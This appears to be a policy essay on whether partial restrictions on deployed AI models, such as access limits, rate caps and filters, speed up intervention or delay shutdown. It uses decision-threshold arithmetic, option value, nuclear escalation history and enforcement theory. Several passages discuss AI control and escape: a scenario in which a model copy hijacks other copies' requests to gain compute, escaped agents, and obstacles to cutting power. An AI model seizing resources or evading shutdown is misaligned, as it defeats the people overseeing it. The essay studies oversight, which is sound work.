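# Do graduated restrictions make AI interventions more credible, or do they delay shutdown?

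## The two claims and the measures short of shutdown

AI companies sometimes learn that a model is dangerous only after the public has begun to use it. A user may find a way around the safety filters, or the model may behave in ways that testing did not reveal. The company, or a government with power over it, then has to decide how much of the service to withdraw, often before anyone knows how serious the danger is. It can order a full shutdown, which withdraws the model from all users but does not necessarily delete it. Or it can impose a graduated restriction, also called a partial measure, which leaves the model partly in service but limits it, for instance by blocking some users, slowing access or disabling a feature.

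Supporters and opponents of the milder options disagree about whether they make people safer. Supporters expect companies and governments to use a cheap, reversible limit earlier than a shutdown, and courts to accept it more readily. Opponents fear that a partial measure gives false comfort, that escalating to stricter measures takes too long when harm happens quickly, and that the ability to shut a system down weakens in the meantime.

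### Five kinds of response

The idea of a planned set of responses for models already in use goes back largely to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Most safety work at the time dealt with testing before release. The authors borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for incidents they failed to prevent, and sorted the possible responses into five kinds:

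1. Limits on users. The company blocks particular people or groups, or keeps access only for an approved list. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has blocked users in Italy.
2. Limits on access frequency. The company caps the number of prompts that a user can submit in an hour.
3. Limits on capabilities or features. A filter stops answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus.
4. Limits on uses. The company forbids customers to build the model into high-stakes products such as self-driving cars.
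5. Shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output.

A company can combine these measures or arrange them as an escalation ladder, which is a list ordered from mildest to most severe, with a rule or judgement for when to move up. Each measure on the list is called a step, and the evidence or event that justifies taking it is called a trigger.

One of the report's invented scenarios shows graduated restrictions in use. A language model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions because one running copy has hijacked requests meant for other copies to gain computing power. Under a rule the company set in advance, access is automatically cut off for everyone except a short list of essential customers when users mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory. Staff study what those customers still receive, conclude by five in the morning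 that there has been a hack, and shut the model down while the chief executive is asleep. They later discover that the model itself was the hacker. Both sides of the dispute could cite this story, because the partial step needed no meeting and preserved the traffic staff used to identify the hack, but it also left a dangerous model running for some customers in the meantime.

O'Brien and colleagues thought that firms would hesitate to shut down a model even when they had good reason to. Shutdown can break the products that other businesses have built on the model, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. The company loses revenue and reputation, and it may lose customers to a rival or face legal claims under its service contracts. A cautious firm may also be the only one to take these losses, since competitors need not withdraw a model with the same fault. They expected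 firms to become more reluctant as more businesses came to depend on each model. Microsoft withdrew Tay, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on them.

The 2023 report left companies to choose a response case by case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead ties the response to severity. It assigns monitoring and isolating particular systems to its lowest class of incident, and shutting down power and other critical infrastructure to its highest. Other papers also consider responses from outside the developer. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which draws its categories from real incidents, lists restrictions on systems and features alongside court action, regulation and bans on sale or procurement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says authorities may need a way to shut AI down quickly in an emergency,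 as well as slower tools for restricting it in ordinary times.

Companies and legislators have adopted the vocabulary too. One company's safety framework lists reduced access, a return to an earlier version and, as a last resort, removal from the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faulted it for not stating precisely what would trigger removal. In Congress, the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

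### Narrow and broad measures

A measure's severity depends little on which part of the technology it acts on. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a series of "intervention levels", from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an owner with the technical ability to intervene, who may not be the model's developer. At every level, the owner can act narrowly or broadly. For example, a network's owner can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data centre's owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

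So an official cannot rank measures only by whether they affect software or hardware. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest starting from the incident instead. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or limiting access may be enough. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software) has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to act together and accept more disruption.

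A measure that is narrow on paper may also turn out to be broad in practice. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that in June 2026 a US order to cut off foreign nationals led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone, because it could not reliably sort users by nationality. The broadest measures may be unavailable when someone wants to use them. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly. Even if they could, on-site backup power might keep the system running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

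### Hosted models and downloaded weights

All five kinds of response depend on control over access. A company has that control when it hosts a model, running it on servers the company controls and letting users reach it through a website or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). It loses control when it publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a host's options as monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating safeguards, and discontinuing the model. The company can't do any of these things to a downloaded copy.

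*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the model's weights, which were being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish safety filters alongside the weights, but users can easily switch them off.

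Some control over downloadable models remains after release. Websites that distribute models can remove them, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Most large-scale AI services run in data centres owned by cloud companies, and O'Brien and colleagues note that these companies could help to detect and shut down a harmful service even when its weights are public. Neither measure affects a private copy on someone's own machine. Most of the opportunity to graduate restrictions on downloadable models therefore comes before publication, when a developer can give partial access first and watch what people do with it. If a hosted model is stolen or leaked, its developer can lose control of copies in the same way.

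### The case for graduated restriction

Supporters make two claims. The first is that partial measures lower the threshold for acting. A company whose only choices are shutdown and doing nothing will wait for strong evidence, because a false alarm is expensive. Weaker evidence is enough if the company can take an inexpensive step and reverse it the next day. O'Brien and colleagues made this argument about AI. They described a range of measures partly to "lower the barrier" to precautionary action, and proposed a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. This argument is based on incentives, without data on how companies behave.

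The other claim is that a limited measure is more legally defensible, with a better chance of surviving a challenge in court. Many legal systems demand proportionality, which means that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than needed and do no more harm than it prevents. Some also apply a least-restrictive-means test, which asks whether a milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. In a related argument about the June 2026 order, Rozenshtein said that to defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would need to show that Anthropic's existing safeguards, which blocked only certain requests, were insufficient. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

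His point concerns one order under export-control law, while the general principle and the rulings behind it come from other fields. Under the least-restrictive-means test, a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works as well as the stricter one. Feldgoise and colleagues include the same condition when they advise officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism "that will halt the incident".

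### The case against

The first of the three objections is false reassurance, the belief that a partial measure removes more of the danger than it does. Perez (2026) gives the technical grounds for this objection in *The Law of Stop*, which identifies at least six sites where someone can halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. A halt at one site can leave the activity running. A program that loses access to one tool may find another. If the model stops producing output, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. A halt also doesn't reverse payments or recall messages that have already gone out.

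This warning applies to incomplete shutdowns as much as to deliberate partial measures. It does not establish how people behave afterwards. The idea that people who take a partial step then relax, or lose interest in a fuller one, comes from research on other hazards.

One objection to graduated restrictions is that escalation takes too long. O'Brien and colleagues raised this problem themselves, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They proposed automatic triggers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange or shut down a nuclear reactor. Perez points out that some catastrophic harms would unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record, and that Chinese rules on generative AI put suspension of a service last, after warnings, public criticism and orders to correct.

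Whether graduated restrictions delay shutdown depends largely on whether the decision-maker must start with the mildest one. A severity scale like the one in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lets a government go straight to the harshest response, but this depends on someone judging the severity correctly in the first minutes.

The remaining objection is atrophy, the loss through disuse of the practical, legal or political ability to shut a system down. Writers on AI have argued parts of this. O'Brien and colleagues expected growing dependence on a model to make it harder to withdraw, and Perez wants a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop. But dependence grows whenever a model stays in service, with or without restrictions, so an opponent of partial measures has to show that they keep a dangerous model in service longer than it would otherwise have stayed. The claim that disuse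 itself degrades a shutdown system comes from other industries.

None of these writers rejects partial measures. O'Brien and colleagues treat the difficulties as problems to solve, and Perez wants lawmakers to weigh both the risk of stopping too little and the risk of stopping too much.

### Credible and decisive

A measure is credible if the people it is meant to influence believe that someone will use it. It is decisive if using it would end the danger. Measures often have only one of these properties. Suppose a regulator threatens, over a modest fault, to remove a model that hospitals and banks depend on. Removal would be decisive, but the developer may doubt that the regulator would do it. The developer will readily believe that the regulator would cap prompts per hour, but a cap does little if a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

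The outcome of another scenario in O'Brien and colleagues depends on this difference. Attackers are getting past a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers keeping the service open only to approved customers, but realises that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws the model entirely.

The claims for graduation are mostly about credibility, because they concern whether anyone will act and whether the action will remain in force. False reassurance and slow escalation are about decisiveness. Atrophy concerns the credibility of shutdown itself, which matters to both sides because a developer has less reason to respect lesser restrictions if it does not believe a shutdown could follow.

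### What each kind of evidence could settle

A formal decision model can show under which assumptions a minor early step leads a company to act sooner, and under which it leads the company to delay shutdown. Using the model requires estimates, such as how much of the danger a given restriction removes. Theories of escalation and enforcement can explain why a firm might believe that a small penalty will be imposed but doubt that a large one will. These theories were developed for rival states and regulated industries, so applying them to AI must be justified separately.

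Legal defensibility is the easiest of the five claims to check. Court rulings show whether judges reject broad measures because a narrower one was available, and statutes show which steps a government may take and in what order. Neither can establish that the narrower measure would have kept people safe. The best evidence on false reassurance would come from experiments in which researchers give some people a partial safeguard and see whether they take more risks or lose interest in a stronger one. However, volunteers making a hypothetical choice may behave differently from executives with revenue at stake.

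The record of deployed AI systems shows what companies and governments did and how long they took, but rarely what they would have done with other options. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. This is evidence that stopping is rare, but it does not show whether anyone would have acted if a milder option had been available.

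Older industries have longer histories, so researchers can follow a hazard from the first restriction to the final withdrawal, though an aircraft fault or a failing bank may develop at a very different speed from an AI incident. Tests of shutdown systems provide partial evidence about atrophy, because they can show whether equipment works after long disuse but not whether a company or a government would still be willing to use it.

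## What a decision model shows about partial measures

Supporters of graduated restriction expect a company to need less evidence for a limit that disrupts little than for a shutdown. Doctors make similar judgements when they suspect a disease they cannot confirm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. In each case the doctor acts once the probability of disease passes a threshold, which depends on the harm of treating someone who is healthy and of leaving someone who is sick untreated. *The threshold model revisited* describes how the physicians Pauker and Kassirer calculated this threshold as the probability at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. A company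 that suspects its AI model is dangerous can make a similar calculation.

### Three thresholds

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and H the harm that follows if it is real and the company does nothing. A shutdown costs C, which includes lost revenue and disruption to customers. Assume for now that a shutdown prevents all of the harm. A partial measure costs c and prevents a share e of the harm. H, C and c have to be in the same unit, so someone must put a price on injuries and deaths.

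The company compares the expected loss from each choice, which is the average loss it would suffer if it faced the same situation many times:

- Doing nothing: pH
- Partial measure: c + (1 − e)pH
- Shutdown: C

If shutdown is the only alternative to doing nothing, it is the better choice when its cost, C, is less than the harm it prevents, pH, which means p is above C/H. A partial measure is better than doing nothing when its cost, c, is less than the harm it prevents, epH, which means p is above c/(eH). If the partial measure is available, shutdown has to be better than that too. Shutdown costs an extra C − c and prevents an extra (1 − e)pH of harm, so it is better than the partial measure only when p is above (C − c)/((1 − e)H).

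Suppose that H is 100, C is 40, c is 5 and e is 0.5. A company whose only tool is shutdown should use it when p passes 0.40. With the partial measure available, the company should restrict the AI model when p passes 0.10 and shut it down when p passes 0.70.

Between 0.10 and 0.40, this company restricts an AI model that it would otherwise have left alone, as supporters say, but between 0.40 and 0.70 it restricts one that it would otherwise have shut down, as opponents say. A partial measure is worth having only if its cost as a share of the cost of shutdown, c/C, is smaller than the share of harm it prevents, e. Any measure that meets this condition both lowers the threshold for acting and raises the threshold for shutdown.

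A later shutdown is therefore not necessarily a mistake. At p = 0.6, the expected loss is 60 from doing nothing, 40 from shutdown and 35 from the restriction. The company accepts some remaining danger because there is a 40 per cent chance that the alarm is false and a shutdown would be wasted.

Medicine has a close parallel. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how a doctor decides whether to treat tuberculosis when an imperfect test is available. Having the test replaces the single treatment threshold with two. Below the lower one, the doctor rules out the disease without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Unlike a test, which provides information, a restriction mainly reduces harm, although it may also provide some information.

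The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the harm. If H is 1,000 instead of 100, they fall to 0.04 for shutdown alone, 0.01 for the restriction and 0.07 for shutdown once the restriction exists. A company facing a possible catastrophe should therefore move from the restriction to shutdown while it still thinks the danger unlikely. The restriction's effectiveness also matters. In the original example, a restriction that prevents 65 per cent or more of the harm makes shutdown the worse choice even when the danger is certain.

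### When the restriction works less well than expected

In this decision model, false reassurance means overestimating e. Suppose the company believes that its restriction prevents half of the harm, when it really prevents a fifth. It should shut the AI model down once p reaches about 0.44, but it keeps the restriction in place until 0.70. At p = 0.6 it expects a loss of 35, but the true expected loss is 53, which is 13 more than the loss from shutdown. The same mistake makes the company restrict models too readily at low probabilities, since the restriction reduces the expected loss only when p is above 0.25, but the losses from doing so are small.

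A company that overrates a partial measure could be better off without it. If every value of p is equally likely, a restriction that really prevents half of the harm reduces the average loss by 4.5, compared with having to choose between shutdown and doing nothing. If it prevents a fifth but the company believes it prevents half, having the restriction raises the average loss by 2.7. If the company knows that the figure is a fifth, the restriction still reduces the average loss by about 0.3. So opponents of partial measures need evidence that people systematically overrate them, not just evidence that the measures are weak.

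Uncertainty about e is less of a problem than bias. A company that gives equal odds to 0.2 and 0.8 can use the average, 0.5, provided that the restriction is no less effective when the danger is real. Underestimates also cause losses. If the restriction prevents half of the harm but the company believes it prevents only a fifth, the company will shut the model down at p = 0.6 and lose 5 more than it needed to.

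Estimating e is difficult because harm does not fall in proportion to the amount of service withdrawn. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how widely its effects spread. Blocking half of an AI model's users might halve the number of harmful actions, but it will reduce harm much less if the dangerous users keep access or if one harmful answer is enough to cause most of the damage.

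*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could produce an estimate. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, then adds time for obstacles such as account bans. Experts judge how long an attacker would persist, and the developer estimates the risk without the AI model, with the model but no safeguards, and with both. The share of the model's added risk that the safeguards remove corresponds to e.

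The method would give an estimate for one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers can get around current safeguards. It also found that the overall effectiveness of safeguards remains uncertain, partly because developers lack shared ways to measure it. An estimate can also go out of date, so Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, since safeguards may weaken as more people try to defeat them. Measurements from real restrictions, where they exist, are a better guide than a value chosen for an example.

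### How much delay costs

The thresholds so far apply to a single decision, but escalating through several restrictions takes time. Suppose a company has four steps before shutdown and reviews each for three days. If it must start at the first step, it reaches shutdown after 12 days. By then, harm that doubles every day will be 4,096 times as great as at the start, while harm that doubles every 30 days will be about 1.3 times as great.

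A restriction reduces harm in the meantime, but how long it delays the harm depends on how fast the harm grows. Cutting harm by half delays it by one doubling, which is a day if harm doubles daily and a month if it doubles every 30 days. Cutting it by 90 per cent delays it by a little over three days in the fast case and about 100 days in the slow one. A restriction that slows the growth itself does more. If harm that doubled daily now doubles every two days, it grows 64-fold over 12 days instead of 4,096-fold, but that is still a poor result if the company could have shut the model down on the first day.

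However, a company without partial measures may also be slow to act, because it waits for stronger evidence. Suppose the danger is real and each day's evidence raises p by 0.05, starting from zero. With the thresholds of the first example, a company that can restrict the AI model restricts it on day 2 and shuts it down on day 14. A company that can only shut the model down does so on day 8. The first company therefore halves the harm for six days while the second does nothing, but then lets half of the harm continue for six days after the second has shut its model down.

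If harm is the same every day, those effects cancel out, and the first company has kept part of its service running for longer. If harm doubles daily, the harm let through in the later period is 64 times the harm prevented in the earlier one. If it doubles every 30 days, the harm let through is only about 15 per cent greater than the harm prevented. A company that knew harm was doubling daily should act at a lower p, because H grows while it waits.

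A developer can reduce the delay by acting on a forecast. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer estimates risk a month ahead, including the worst case in which safeguards suddenly stop working. It has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the forecast passes an agreed limit. The month is meant to give the developer enough time to notice and fix a problem, though Clymer and colleagues call the figure arbitrary. Harm that doubles every 30 days would double once in that time, but harm that doubles daily would grow about a billion-fold, and no forecast is likely to be accurate over that range.

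### What a restriction does to the evidence

Supporters may reply that each step gives staff useful time to investigate. Whether that time is useful depends on how people discover the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires more use of a technology, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. A restriction helps with learning by waiting but may interfere with learning by doing.

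Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives a formula that shows the size of the problem. Let x be the level of use, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a real danger has a probability x of revealing itself in a given period. If the period passes without any sign of harm, the updated probability of danger is

p(1 − x) / (p(1 − x) + 1 − p).

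If a company starts with p = 0.6, a quiet month at 90 per cent of full use lowers p to 0.13, while a quiet month at 10 per cent lowers it only to 0.57. A company that cuts use to 10 per cent and interprets that month as it would a quiet month in normal service will conclude that the AI model is probably safe, even though the month provided almost no evidence of that. This error is different from overestimating e, though the same company could easily make both.

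Gans wrote about how fast society should adopt AI, and found that the prospect of learning favours faster adoption when people learn from use and can reverse adoption. But people who learn this way discover the harm by suffering it. If researchers can find the danger in a laboratory, the probability of discovery does not depend on x, so restricting the public service does not make the danger harder to find. A company with a copy of the suspect model and a record of its actions may be able to find the danger this way, though this is less likely if the danger comes from how large numbers of people behave when they use the model.

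A small trial may also reveal more than its size suggests. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the probability of learning something from a limited release rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. With one plausible setting of their formula, a trial with a tenth of the users needed to guarantee a result has a 32 per cent chance of producing one. They recommend that a regulator either allow release or require a trial with limited users, and then decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. Their example of such a trial is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

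The trial in the decision model comes before general release. Restricting an AI model that is already deployed resembles such a trial only if the remaining users can reveal the danger. Limiting access to trusted customers may be the best way to prevent misuse, but those customers are unlikely to show what a malicious user could do.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the benefit of leaving a decision until more is known "option value." Arrow and Fisher applied the idea to natural environments in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People can develop a wilderness later if they preserve it now, but they cannot restore it after development, so uncertainty about its future worth is a reason to preserve it. Dixit and Pindyck made a similar argument about business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that cannot recover the cost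 of a factory may do well to wait for news about demand, even if the factory looks profitable today.

The two traditions measure slightly different things. According to Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, the environmental version is the value of learning if people preserve the environment, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of preserving it when learning is possible. For a dangerous AI model, it matters more that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as the OECD notes about public policy in general. Permanent harm is a reason to act early, but a shutdown could also permanently drive away customers or end an essential service, which is a reason to wait.

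Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, modelled a pollutant that builds up over time and calculated how unrecoverable policy costs can justify waiting, while lasting damage can justify acting sooner. In one example, cutting emissions to zero costs $2 billion that society cannot recover. Without uncertainty, the policy is worthwhile once each accumulated ton causes $16 of damage a year. When future damage is uncertain, the threshold rises to $32. At $20, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore favour acting at once, although waiting is better when option value is included. In another example, the policy should begin when 13.05 million tons have accumulated if the pollutant decays by 2 per cent a year, but at 6.74 million tons if it never decays.

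In Pindyck's calculations, greater uncertainty always led to more delay, even when policymakers could reduce emissions gradually. This was because even a small cut committed society to a permanent cost, while a short wait added only a short period's emissions. Neither assumption fits AI especially well. A company can often restore a model it has shut down, and even a short wait adds a lot of harm when harm grows quickly. Pindyck himself thought that treating all policy costs as unrecoverable might be extreme.

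Suppose, in the first example, that a week of testing will reveal for certain whether the danger is real. The company can restrict the AI model during that week at a cost of 1, which halves the harm, and then shut it down at a cost of 40 if the test confirms the danger. Or it can shut the model down immediately. A permanent shutdown costs 40 whatever the test shows. If the company can restore the service after a false alarm, the week offline costs 8. The table gives the probability of danger above which immediate shutdown is the better choice.

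| | Shutdown is permanent | Company can restore service |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted harm in the first week would be 10 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Unrestricted harm in the first week would be 40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The threshold falls in both rows if the shutdown is reversible or if more of the harm occurs in the first week. Supporters of graduated restriction often count reversibility as an advantage of partial measures. A company that makes full shutdown easier to reverse gains some of that advantage and has less need for the partial measure.

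Waiting has option value only if the choice will still be available afterwards. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a staged decision is a true option only if there is a credible right to act later, the possible loss is limited, and the process ends in a meaningful decision. A temporary restriction fails these conditions if the company cannot carry out a shutdown, if the harm during testing could be enormous, or if nobody has to make a decision when the test ends.

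The company can also lose the option while it waits. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, and verifying that every copy is gone is prohibitively difficult. If someone might steal the model's weights during the week of testing, the company should include the loss of control in H. Such harm also limits what later correction can achieve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* finds that review and reversal cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible.

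Koh and Sanguanmoo use option value to argue for an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, adjusted as information arrives. They prove that it gives a regulator the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how a firm learns or how much risk it wants to take. Under their assumptions, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to replace later, which bears on whether firms will find it credible. But the scale of the technology can never fall in their model, so the result supports restricting growth early but cannot show when to withdraw an AI model that is already in wide use.

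### What the arithmetic leaves out

The threshold formulas assume that shutdown prevents all of the harm. If the company's shutdown misses some copies or leaves some instructions running, the thresholds rise and the company becomes more dependent on partial measures. In the first example, if shutdown prevents only 90 per cent of the harm, the threshold for shutdown alone rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and the threshold once the partial measure exists rises from 0.70 to about 0.88.

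They also assume that the decision-maker counts everyone's losses. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a developer may release a product that is harmful overall because it considers only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose a company bears the full cost of any measure but only half of the harm. With the figures from the first example, it will restrict its AI model when p passes 0.20 and will never prefer shutdown to the restriction, however high p is. Without the partial measure, it would do nothing until p reached 0.80 and then shut the model down. Opponents of partial measures can point to the lost shutdown above 0.80, while supporters can point out that the company now acts between 0.20 and 0.80.

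Nobody can measure p directly, either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the evidence is good for some dangers, such as harm from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but much thinner for others. Two careful people may disagree about whether p is 0.05 or 0.5, and that difference matters more than whether the ladder has three steps or four.

The costs can change as well. If customers become more dependent on an AI model while a restriction keeps it in service, C rises. An increase from 40 to 50 raises the threshold for shutdown from 0.70 to 0.90, so a company that was close to shutting the model down may no longer have sufficient reason to. The formulas also treat the danger as fixed, but people respond to the measures. Attackers look for ways around a restriction, and developers adjust to what they expect a regulator to do next.

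## Escalation theory and enforcement theory

A threat to shut down a widely used AI model is hard to believe partly because a shutdown would hurt the regulator as well as the developer. The public might object, and the developer would probably sue. Once the developer has broken a rule, carrying out the threat would expose the regulator to these reactions without undoing the harm. The developer can foresee this, so it may not believe the threat even if the regulator is sincere.

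Suppose a developer weighs its gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the regulator imposes it. A shutdown would cost the developer 100, but the developer puts the probability of one at 2 per cent, so the expected penalty is 2. A fine would cost it 10, and it puts the probability at 70 per cent, so the expected penalty is 7. If breaking the rule is worth 5, only the threat of a fine deters the developer. If it is worth 20, neither threat does.

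Military strategists studied this problem during the Cold War, when the threatened penalty was nuclear war. Scholars of regulation later studied it in mines, factories and nursing homes.

### From massive retaliation to flexible response

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, announced that the United States would rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate, by means and at places of its own choosing. Under this policy, which became known as massive retaliation, even a local attack by conventional forces might bring a nuclear response. The policy cost less than keeping armies wherever an attack might come. Critics such as the political scientist William Kaufmann replied that nobody would believe the threat in a minor dispute. Their case grew stronger as the Soviet Union built bombers and missiles that could reach American cities, because a president who carried out the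 threat would invite an attack on the United States.

Maxwell Taylor, a retired general, proposed "flexible response" in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960). A president with forces suited to wars of every size could answer an attack at its own level instead of having to choose between nuclear war and giving way. The Kennedy administration took up the idea, and NATO adopted it in 1967. Some European governments worried that a United States able to fight a limited war in Europe might be less willing to use nuclear weapons to defend it.

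The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) how a country can make a threat believable when carrying it out would also hurt the country itself. It can remove its own chance to back down, like an army that burns the bridges behind it. Or it can take a limited step that creates some risk of a war neither side wants, which shows that it will accept the risk even if it would never choose the war. A limited response can also correct an aggressor's mistake, since an aggressor that expected no resistance may stop when it meets some. Schelling added that such a correction works only if the aggression takes time.

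An automatic trigger is the nearest AI equivalent to burning bridges in Schelling's theory, because it takes the decision away from executives when the costs of intervening are most vivid. Schelling's other method, deliberately raising the risk of a disaster, transfers badly because it is of little use to a regulator trying to prevent one.

Herman Kahn, another American strategist, gave escalation its best-known image. His *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 steps, sorted into seven groups, from diplomatic disagreement to all-out nuclear war. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), Kahn offered the steps as an aid to thought and warned against treating them as a fixed template. In 1960 he had written as though nobody could control escalation. Prospect links his change of mind to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear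 confrontation step by step.

According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), Kahn also thought Americans were reluctant to use moderate force early and too ready to use excessive force later. Supporters of graduated restriction expect a company with no partial measures to behave in much the same way.

His critics doubted that real conflicts follow such a ladder. The Harvard Crimson (1965) complained that his abstract models left out who was fighting whom, and why. Arms Control Wonk objects that he relied on rational choice, which might be rare once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Even when the steps are clearly listed, the other side may not interpret them as intended.

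### How small steps can weaken a threat

A mild first step may suggest that whoever takes it is unwilling to go further. Suppose a developer thinks a regulator is equally likely to be resolute, meaning it would eventually order a shutdown, or irresolute. The developer expects a resolute regulator to begin with a small restriction 40 per cent of the time, and an irresolute one to do so 80 per cent of the time. If the regulator begins with a small restriction, the developer should lower the probability it assigns to the regulator being resolute from one half to one third.

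The regulator can avoid this by committing in advance to always start with the small restriction. The developer then can't infer from the first step which kind of regulator it faces, because both kinds would take it. It finds out only by seeing whether the regulator takes the second step.

Gradual pressure also gives an opponent time to adapt. People trying to misuse a model can study each new filter before the next one arrives, and a developer facing a slow series of orders can prepare a lawsuit against the order it fears most.

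An opponent that knows each threshold can also stay just below it. Strategists call this "salami tactics", because each slice is too thin to justify a response. For example, a fault that spoiled 2.9 per cent of answers would not have set off the 3 per cent trigger in O'Brien and colleagues' hijacking scenario. A regulator can add small violations together or keep the threshold vague, though a vague threshold is hard to automate. A single severe threat has the same problem, because every violation too small to justify it goes unpunished.

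### The bombing of North Vietnam

Operation Rolling Thunder, the US bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968, is the standard example of gradual escalation that failed. American leaders hoped that slowly rising pressure would persuade North Vietnam's government to stop supporting the war in South Vietnam. The early raids hit the southern part of North Vietnam. Later raids moved north and hit oil depots and power stations, and the US sometimes paused the bombing to invite negotiation. President Johnson limited the campaign partly because he feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war. North Vietnam dispersed its fuel, built up its air defences with foreign help and kept sending troops south.

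Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific for most of the campaign, argued in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978) that early, heavy bombing could have succeeded and that gradual escalation gave North Vietnam time to prepare. People who agree with him point to the much heavier American bombing in 1972 and the peace agreement Hanoi signed the following January.

The political scientist Robert Pape disagreed in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He argued that the guerrilla war of the 1960s needed so few supplies from the North that no bombing campaign, sudden or gradual, could have stopped it. By 1972 Hanoi was fighting with tanks and large conventional units, which depended on fuel and transport that aircraft could destroy. The United States had also reduced its demands, and the agreement let northern troops stay in the South.

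Schelling himself had doubts about bombing North Vietnam. Fred Kaplan reports in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that when an official asked for his advice, Schelling thought a campaign would work within two or three weeks or not at all. His advice suggests trying a small step briefly and treating its failure as information, which the actual campaign did not do.

The history supports the claim that North Vietnam used the time to adapt. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a sudden attack would have worked, because the United States did not try one in 1965.

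### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators had their own version of the argument over massive retaliation. Some scholars thought firms obey the law only when they fear punishment, while most regulators preferred persuasion. Baldwin and Black (2008) recount in *Really Responsive Regulation* that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called this dispute sterile in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and asked when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade.

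Their answer draws on "tit for tat", a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates until the other side cheats, then retaliates until the other side cooperates again. The political scientist John Scholz had shown that this could be a regulator's best strategy against firms that care only about money. Braithwaite, who had interviewed executives and watched inspectors, found that firms have mixed motives. If a regulator only persuades, firms exploit it when they are thinking about profit. If it mostly punishes, it offends managers who want to do the right thing, and they stop cooperating.

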